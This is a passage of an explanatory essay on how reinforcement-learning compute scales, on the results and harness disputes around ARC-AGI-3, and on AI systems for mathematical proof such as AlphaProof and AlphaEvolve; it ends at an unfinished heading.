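With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

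H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. At a success rate of 10 per cent it is 0.47 bits, and at 1 per cent it is 0.08, because the model nearly always fails and a failure tells it little. Results are equally uninformative when the model nearly always succeeds. Self-play keeps p close to one half automatically, since the opponent is about as strong as the learner.

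DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical attempt. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token. On long software tasks, where an attempt may take a million tokens, the factor is three million.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord lists several reasons why they may matter less than they seem. Partial credit can provide more than one bit, as it did in Manufactoria, where models were scored for passing some of the tests. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while much of pre-training goes into predicting the exact wording of text that hardly matters.

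The argument also doesn't fully explain the shallow slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 30,000 times as much compute, its curve would move to the right on a logarithmic chart but stay just as steep. The curve flattens only if the disadvantage grows during training, which could happen if answers get longer. If the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves its slope against the logarithm of compute. Answers did grow longer when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, but OpenAI's charts don't show whether the same happened with o1. If it did, a developer could make the slope steeper by controlling the length of answers.

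Ord suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits the breadth of what models learn. Pre-training covers every subject people write about, and each new GPT model had abilities that its developers had not aimed for. Reinforcement learning improves performance on the tasks that developers select. If Ord is right, a higher score on a mathematics benchmark is now weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it was in 2023. Ord does not test this hypothesis, but it is consistent with the Berkeley experiments, in which training on mathematics improved performance in some other subjects and reduced it in others.

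### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, and that extra inference is often the better use of compute for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking. But it adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that were previously impossible with any amount of inference. The exchange rate does not apply to those tasks, because it assumes that more inference can substitute for reinforcement learning.

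Epoch AI thinks the evidence for the factor of 10,000 is weak because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts have few points, and the slopes may depend on details that outsiders cannot see. Ord partly answers the first complaint in his November paper, which reproduces a version of the o1 chart with relative amounts of compute marked and confirms that each axis covers a factor of about 100. The other complaints still apply, and nearly all the data on training comes from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

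Better algorithms could also make the training curve steeper. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. If OpenAI's training slope doubled and its inference slope stayed the same, training and inference compute would be worth about the same, and the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of total spending, so its early curves may understate what is possible.

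The reply's other main point is that the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones and train models to reason more briefly, while software and chips also improve. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold per year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a capability that costs 100 times too much for most users becomes affordable in two to three years.

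Epoch AI warns that the fall in costs may slow down and that benchmarks may exaggerate it, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Falling costs are also only a partial reply to Ord's argument, because they make last year's best performance cheap, while he is mainly concerned with the cost of reaching the next level. They matter more for forecasting how widely people will use AI than for forecasting what the best system will be able to do.

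### ScaleRL and the ceiling on a training run

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) on reinforcement learning experiments and published the conditions, which OpenAI's charts leave out. Most runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems for testing and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps.

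They found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems.

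The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and predicted the rest. They got a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. At 50,000 GPU-hours, the model should therefore have made

1 / (1 + (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70) = 0.93

or 93 per cent of its total gain. If it started at a pass rate of 40 per cent (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would now be at 40 + 0.93 × 24.5, or 62.8 per cent. At 100,000 GPU-hours, it would have made 97.7 per cent of the gain and be at 63.9 per cent.

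The measured results closely followed the prediction. But the test was easier than the amount of compute suggests, because the curve was already nearly flat. In this example, doubling the compute adds about one percentage point, and the researchers put the uncertainty in the ceiling at about two points. Predicting no further change would have been almost as accurate. In their shorter tests, the researchers used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict results over the next 8,000, but the fitted curve had already covered about 90 per cent of the gain by the end of the first 8,000.

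The prediction still depended on the choice of formula. A power law, the usual formula for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent when fitted to the same first half of the run. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that prediction to 74 per cent but did not change the S-curve's. The researchers chose the S-curve partly because it fitted their runs better, so its success on those runs is weaker evidence than success on other researchers' runs would be.

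With these parameters, the model goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its gain as compute increases by a factor of only 13, whereas OpenAI's training line for o1 and o3 kept rising over a factor of 10,000. A model can learn only so much from a fixed set of problems, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI added new problems or better models as it went. If so, OpenAI's line reflects both compute and a good deal of human work, and more compute alone would have produced a smaller gain.

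#### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of the training method at a time to see whether each change moved the performance ceiling or only made the model approach it faster.

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. Training used one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO and similar methods divide one of these probabilities by the other, so small mismatches distort the updates. When the researchers calculated the model's last layer with more digits, the ceiling rose from 52 to 61 per cent. The fitted curve implies that the less precise version would not have reached 61 per cent with any amount of compute.

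The ceiling also depended on the update formula, and two newer methods, CISPO and GSPO, reached a clearly higher one than GRPO and its variant DAPO. GRPO and DAPO stop learning from a token once its probability has changed by more than a set limit, while CISPO limits such a token's weight but keeps learning from it.

Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Allowing about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 61 to 64.5 per cent. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 71 per cent and beat the smaller model's best result using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

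Other choices mostly affected speed, including how the researchers averaged the updates over tokens and answers, how they scaled the advantages, and whether they penalised long answers. Letting the model keep writing answers while its parameters changed mainly saved time, because processors no longer sat idle.

The distinction is not clear-cut. The researchers combined the best choices in a method they called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings hardly differed, and reversing a choice mostly affected speed. Even the extra precision made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one. Apparently, when one good choice is removed, the others can make up for it.

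A method can look better in a short run and do worse in a long one. From a starting pass rate of 40 per cent, the fitted curves put the model at about 60 per cent after 10,000 GPU-hours if its answers are kept short and at 51 per cent if they may be long. At 50,000 GPU-hours, the model reaches 61 per cent with short answers and 63 per cent with long ones. Khatri and colleagues see Sutton's lesson in this, because the method worth having is the one that keeps improving with compute. Brooks's reply to Sutton also applies, because people had to find the changes that raised the ceiling.

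The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves measure local generalisation in Chollet's sense. Scores on AIME also rose with training, which suggests that the skill carried over to separate problems. But some runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the test problems kept rising, so a forecast based on the test problems alone would not have predicted the stall.

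### Straight lines and S-curves

Several groups in 2026 used a simpler formula, in which performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C / C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute and b is the slope. This describes OpenAI's charts, but it has no ceiling, and eventually it must predict an accuracy above 100 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley compared the two formulas on their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Up to step 200, the two curves were often almost impossible to tell apart. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better.

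Their simplified model, in which training shifts a language model between strategies, explains why both formulas fit. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. If the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes by no more than about 30 percentage points, either formula stays within about 1 per cent of the simplified model's actual path. A good fit over such a range is therefore no evidence about whether a ceiling exists or where it is.

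The predictions were reliable for mathematics, the main subject of training, but often wrong for individual programming and planning tests. Average scores across many tests were easier to predict than scores on single tests. The predictions covered only a doubling of compute, whereas AI forecasts often cover increases of a hundredfold or more.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Total compute doesn't settle the result, because a developer can spend the same budget in different ways. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, a separate group from the one at Berkeley, measured a budget by the number of answers the model writes:

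C = B_p · n · M

Here B_p is the number of problems in each training step, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of steps. The experiments compared different ways of dividing compute among these three quantities. They took about 120,000 GPU-hours and covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. More attempts made the model improve more slowly at first but keep improving for longer. In one set of runs with 32 problems per step, the researchers tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem, and 512 remained the best choice at the largest budgets.

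More attempts per problem helped on easy problems by making the model more reliable at what it could already do, and on hard ones by helping it find rare successes. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts all fail 85 per cent of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from them. With 512 attempts, they all fail only 0.6 per cent of the time. The dispute over pass@k may depend partly on how researchers divide their compute budgets, because a run with few attempts per problem can learn little from rare solutions.

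*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) extends the question to model size and reward quality. Checking only the final answer takes little compute but provides little information. A second model that judges each step provides more, but running it takes additional compute, which the study counts as part of the budget, as a fair comparison must. Any answer to Ord's information argument that relies on richer rewards also has to account for the compute used to produce them.

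Pre-training also affects how much capability reinforcement learning adds. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models first on human play and then through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Longer pre-training continued to improve pass@k at large k. The amount of pre-training that a given amount of reinforcement learning can replace therefore probably varies, because better pre-training gives reinforcement learning a stronger model to start from.

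In games, Zheng and colleagues found that the best batch size and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) follow power laws in training compute. Developers could use such rules to choose the settings for a large run from small ones. Without them, a large run may do badly only because its settings were poor, and a forecaster could mistake that for a limit of the method.

### Meta's curve for Muse Spark

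In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* reported that the model's pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute. Accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly. Meta took the rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model's reasoning had stayed varied. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle that, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests usually overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

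Meta measured compute in training steps and did not report FLOP or GPU-hours. The compute in a step depends on the length of the answers, which changed during training, so nobody outside the company can work out an exchange rate like Ord's from this curve. Meta also said its new pre-training methods matched its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If that is right, pre-training can still improve without more compute, and progress depends less on reinforcement learning than Ord assumed.

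Muse Spark's training included a penalty for long thinking. Meta reports that on AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned under the penalty to solve problems with far fewer tokens. After that, its answers grew longer again and it reached its best scores. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the number of tokens a model uses per answer as well as increase it.

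## ARC-AGI: a test designed to resist memorisation and brute force

Reinforcement learning raises scores on mathematics and programming tests partly because developers know what those tests contain and can train their models on as many similar problems as they like. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score obtained this way reveals little about intelligence. He also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that he hoped nobody could practise for. The puzzles have since gone through three versions, and the scores are evidence about Chollet's view as well as about the models' abilities.

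### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet describes two ways for developers to "buy" skill. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM's team did with Deep Blue, or they can supply training data. To show how far data alone can go, he imagines a program that stores every situation it meets with a good response, then responds to each new situation as it would to the most similar stored one. This program can only handle situations close to those it has seen. But it could master any video game that offers unlimited practice, because its developers could keep adding situations until every new one was close to a stored one. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019, including OpenAI Five, worked in much the same way.

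He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights for how much people value each task, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the system's training and its developers' knowledge. Priors are the useful knowledge a system starts with. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and the starting system supplies 200 of them, its priors are 0.2. Experience is the new, relevant information the system receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.2 reach the same skill on a task with the same generalisation difficulty for both, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.6. Their priors and experience add up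 to 0.4 and 0.8, so the system that needed less experience counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. A practical test has to control them instead, by using tasks that need little prior knowledge and giving very few examples of each.

The formula does not include compute, though Chollet mentions computational efficiency as something others might add. It doesn't penalise a system that performs trillions of calculations on three examples. His disagreement with Sutton is therefore narrower than it appears, because he objects much more to unlimited practice and built-in answers than to calculation.

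### A puzzle and how to search for its rule

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, followed by a new input. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing output exactly, including its size. Each grid is at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. In one puzzle, a red shape moves across the grid until it touches a blue one. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that some developmental psychologists think are innate. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private.

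A computer can look for the rule by trying programs. Someone first writes a set of basic operations, such as picking out the red shape, reflecting the grid, or moving one shape until it touches another. The computer combines these operations in every possible order, runs each combination on the example inputs, and keeps those that reproduce all the example outputs. It then applies the best of the remaining programs to the new input.

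With 100 operations, there are a million programs of three steps and 10 billion of five, so the work grows about as fast as it does in chess. The examples eliminate nearly all of these programs, since a 10 by 10 grid can be coloured in 10¹⁰⁰ ways and few wrong rules will match three outputs exactly. The remaining programs may still give different outputs for the new input. Chollet suggested program search as an approach to ARC, but he wanted the solver to reuse pieces of earlier solutions and learn which programs were likely. He did not expect simply choosing the shortest program to work well.

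In 2020, 913 teams entered the first public competition. The winner used brute-force search over handwritten operations to solve about 20 per cent of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests. Variations on this search method dominated for the next three years.

Even a score of 20 per cent exposed a flaw in the test, by the standards of Chollet's 2019 paper. The program relied on operations supplied by people and on the computer's speed, so its score was little evidence of an ability to acquire a skill. Chollet had already warned that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and he planned public competitions partly to find them.

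### From o3 to 90 per cent on the second version

In 2019 Chollet knew of no existing machine-learning method that could handle ARC, and making language models larger has not been enough to change that. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that base models, answering without a chain of thought, still did poorly on the first version of the test in March 2026, after years of growth in pre-training.

The large gains came from methods that use more computation on each puzzle. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent on the private puzzles with test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on the examples of the puzzle it is trying to solve. That December, Chollet announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent at about 20 dollars per puzzle, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. Paying a person to solve the puzzles cost about 5 dollars each.

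Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, but he did not consider it artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He and his colleagues at ARC Prize now credit o1 and o3 with the first signs of *fluid intelligence* in language models, meaning the ability to reason about something new instead of recalling what was learned. This is a considerable concession, although it fits his earlier claim that pre-training alone would not be enough. o3's results also support Sutton, because a general method overtook handwritten operations by using more compute.

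ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids, but its puzzles required solvers to reason in several steps or apply rules that depend on one another. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training to make sure each one was solvable.

Leading models scored about 3 per cent on the new version in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent at 20 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Its developers used a 4-billion-parameter model, practice puzzles generated automatically, and test-time training. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, matching earlier top scores, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

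#### Practice puzzles by the million

ARC Prize believes that developers' training data had come to cover this kind of puzzle, intentionally or not. A reasoning model can write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and learn from the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so varied and closely spaced that a puzzle in the private test set would hardly be new. Chollet advised in 2019 that a good test should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate unlimited data, but language models have since made ARC puzzles much easier to generate.

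The published evidence for this suspicion is suggestive but limited. ARC Prize's files represent each colour by a number. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the code. The model must have learned the code in training, but it could have come from the public puzzles, which have been online since 2019. This therefore doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of imitations, or how much its score would have fallen without them.

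### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

In 2019 Chollet suggested an interactive version of his test, in which the solver would try out ideas and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, does something similar with small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the 2025 competition, describes ARC-AGI-3 as the first major change of format since 2019, meant to test exploration, planning, memory and the choice of goals.

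The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. ARC Prize built 135 games and published 25 as a demonstration. It uses 55 to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with earlier versions of the test.

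Each completed level earns a score of

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the program took and h is the human baseline, the median among people who completed that level. A program that uses twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that uses ten times as many would score 1 per cent. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a player that completes three levels at the human rate and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

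A model could therefore score 60 per cent by completing every level with about 29 per cent more actions than the baseline, or by completing most levels efficiently and failing the last one in many games. The score alone doesn't show what percentage of the games the model solved.

The scoring discourages only one kind of brute force, which is trying many moves in the game. Thinking does not count as an action, so a model may use any amount of compute before each move. ARC Prize also checked that a program pressing keys at random would rarely succeed, allowing at most one success in 10,000 attempts for most levels.

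People can solve all the games in the sense that some ordinary people can solve each one. Ten people tried each game for the first time, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished. A typical person would probably fail several of the games.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* first reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, under a stricter rule that compared programs with the second-best person instead of the median person. Under both rules, the models made almost no progress in the games.

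The scores then rose quickly. The figures below for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

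A harness is the software that sends a model each new grid, passes the model's action to the game, and determines what the model can remember from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra, which come from the same set of private games. The 37-point difference comes mainly from the harness, so it isn't progress over time. Measuring progress requires comparing scores within one column, and the Standard column is more reliable because it includes more models and because OpenAI itself ran one of the tests in the other column.

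Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, as did the technology news site TNW, which corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

#### The dispute over memory

ARC Prize's original policy was to use no special harness for official scores, because a good harness can contain human insight that the test is supposed to leave out. A team at Duke University built a harness around Opus 4.6 using three public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that the model could perceive the grids well enough but the strategies in the harness did not transfer to unfamiliar games.

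OpenAI objected that the official setup put its models at a disadvantage. After every action, the harness discarded the model's reasoning and kept only its written reply. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with two features of its own interface. One keeps the model's chain of thought between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. The model scored 38.3 per cent, nearly five times the official 7.8 per cent. Because the title refers to a tripling, the two scores may come from different sets of games.

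Chollet largely accepted the objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that he still ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. But he considered general settings fair if the company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and offered them to every customer. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, as long as they reported the settings and the cost.

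ARC Prize now publishes results from two setups. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets each model use its developer's tools for keeping and compressing its reasoning. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

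For Astra, memory mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. With the Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every reasoning-effort setting, including "none". On the Standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent at the highest setting, 17.5 at "low" and 35.2 at "none". The highest setting was also the cheapest on that harness, perhaps because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns. These results don't show a steady improvement with each increase in inference compute.

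### Are the models adapting to new tasks?

ARC Prize's researchers attributed Opus 5's lead in July to better logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan with less help. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 completed five games no model had completed before. The researchers also examined Astra's notes and found that it had invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should follow. A model looking up a memorised solution would not need such notes. The mechanics of the private games were also meant to be unlike anything published, so success on them is better evidence of generalisation than success on the earlier puzzles.

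Before launch, ARC Prize expected that models might learn to complete the games but would need many more actions than people. But with the Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that models tend either to miss a game's mechanics or to understand them and play about as efficiently as people. The March paper had said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovation were still well out of reach. Astra has adapted efficiently within these games but has not shown such innovation.

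Another explanation is that developers have trained their models on games of the same kind. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have asked people to label useful actions and recoveries from mistakes in similar games, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration. The Decoder considers this plausible but has no direct evidence. ARC Prize tries to discount special preparation, but it cannot inspect the companies' training data.

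Results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, give this explanation some support. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other models, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

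A player who knows the rules before touching the controls cannot have learned them by exploring. But a person who has played many puzzle games might guess the rules too, and most people would count that as skill rather than cheating. Whether the model is interpolating in the statistical sense depends on how well it does when its guess is wrong, and the Witness result is unfavourable on that point. But this is only one game in a small private collection, and Ning has been unable to determine what data Anthropic used.

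#### What a game costs

Models still cost more than people. Astra's best run cost 18,817 dollars for 55 games, or about 342 dollars per game, and its best run on the Standard harness cost about 475 dollars per game. ARC Prize paid people 115 dollars for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or about 12.78 dollars per attempt, plus 5 dollars for each game they completed. Astra cost about 27 times as much per attempt. But many people failed, so each human success cost more than each attempt. If only two in ten people finished a game, the minimum for it to be included, each success cost ARC Prize about 69 dollars, and Astra cost about five times as much.

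The cost of a given score can also vary between programs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the earlier versions, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by more than a factor of 1,000. Astra's cost may therefore reflect the methods of September 2026 more than any lasting difference between models and people.

ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a human brain uses during the session, priced as electricity, costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. This figure makes people look vastly more efficient than models because it compares the price of raw energy with the price of a commercial service. The payments to participants are the better comparison for someone deciding whether to hire a person or use a model.

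### What the scores establish

ARC Prize describes Astra as a step change in capability and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of actions, while much human work has none of these. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI systems that improve themselves.

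Critics could fairly complain that the standard changes whenever a model meets it. ARC Prize says its tests should measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, so each version has to be replaced once models solve it. This keeps the tests useful to researchers, but it also means no score on a single version could settle whether a model is generally intelligent.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the deeper problem that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had not established the test's validity, meaning how well it predicts success at other activities, and suggested studying this once programs could solve ARC. ARC Prize points out that scores on its tests rose in late 2024 and 2025, around the time AI agents became useful for programming. That is encouraging, but scores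 on many other benchmarks rose in the same period.

We also can't tell from public evidence how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Base models failed on ARC-AGI-1 and reasoning models succeeded, which suggests that it contributed a good deal. But reasoning models also use more inference compute, and newer ones differ in pre-training, size and probably the practice puzzles they were trained on. Anthropic has not explained the improvement in Opus 5. Astra's score of 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none" doesn't show what its base model could do, because that setting limits reasoning during the test but doesn't undo any training.

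As with pass@k, outsiders cannot isolate the effect because they lack the base models. They would also need versions trained with and without imitation ARC games to separate general reasoning from practice at this kind of game. The best systems' scores on the Standard harness rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in about six months, but nobody outside the companies can yet calculate how much improvement came from a given increase in compute.

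## Mathematics: from olympiad problems to claimed new theorems

ARC-AGI tests generalisation with purpose-made puzzles. Open problems in mathematics also test it, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody has found. As in chess and Go, software can decide whether an attempt at a mathematical problem has succeeded. In 2024, AI systems were solving competition problems for school students. By late 2026, AI companies and their staff were claiming proofs of some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics.

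### Proof as a game

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical arguments for a computer to check. A small part of it, the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check the arguments for gaps, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow.

A Lean proof that the square of every even number is even starts with one fact, that n = 2k for some whole number k, and one goal, to find a whole number m for which n² = 2m. The writer proposes m = 2k². The remaining goal, (2k)² = 2 × 2k², follows by arithmetic, which completes the proof. The facts and goals are like a position in a game, each step is like a move, and reaching a state with no goals left is like winning.

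Lean can therefore provide a verifiable reward, 1 for any proof it accepts and 0 for anything else. But a system that is just starting to learn gets none of the early rewards that self-play provides in Go. Failure is also less informative than in Go, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, a program trained by reinforcement learning to find proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues), published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes the method. Its co-authors include David Silver and Julian Schrittwieser, who had worked on AlphaZero and MuZero.

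Most mathematics is in ordinary language, so AlphaProof first needed a large supply of problems in Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), the system automatically translated 80 million statements, and AlphaProof then had to find the proofs. An inaccurate translation does limited harm at this stage, because the altered statement may still be a useful exercise and Lean checks the proof of the statement as written.

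To prove a statement, AlphaProof searches through possible steps, guided by a neural network, much as AlphaZero searches through moves. When it finds a complete proof, reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to choose the steps that worked. The improved network can then prove harder statements, whose proofs provide new training examples. AlphaProof learned first from human proofs and then mostly from its own.

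For problems that are still too hard after this training, Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* describes a further stage in which the system generates many variants of each problem and trains on them. Some variants are likely to be easier, so the network can earn rewards even while every attempt at the original fails. Partial credit served the same purpose in the Manufactoria experiment. This stage resembles test-time training on ARC puzzles, and it makes training and inference compute harder to distinguish, because the system trains in order to answer a single question.

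AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that together they solved four and scored 28 of 42 points, which is in the silver-medal range. Contestants have nine hours over two days, while the programs took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). The result was not superhuman, since gold medallists scored higher in less time. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached the gold-medal standard.

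The organisers write new problems each year, so AlphaProof could not have memorised the answers. But olympiad problems are meant to be solvable with techniques that well-prepared students know. Nature Asia notes that the researchers report limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

### AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced the same year, searches for mathematical objects. The system keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution. A language model writes altered versions, an automatic scorer runs them, and the search continues from the better ones. If the problem is to pack shapes as tightly as possible, the score might be the density of the packing. AlphaEvolve does not train the language model on the problem, so any improvement during a run comes from search and selection.

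Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to establish new hardness results for the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Hardness results are proofs that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a route within a certain percentage of the shortest one. Other applications include matrix multiplication, computer circuit design and scheduling work in data centres.

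AlphaEvolve's scorer gives it more guidance than Lean gives AlphaProof. A packing that fills 91 per cent of the space scores higher than one that fills 90, so the search can improve in small steps, whereas Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. However, a high score doesn't prove that no better packing exists. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* points out that both systems work only where someone can supply a reliable evaluator. This is possible for algorithms and proofs, but not for much of science.

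### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

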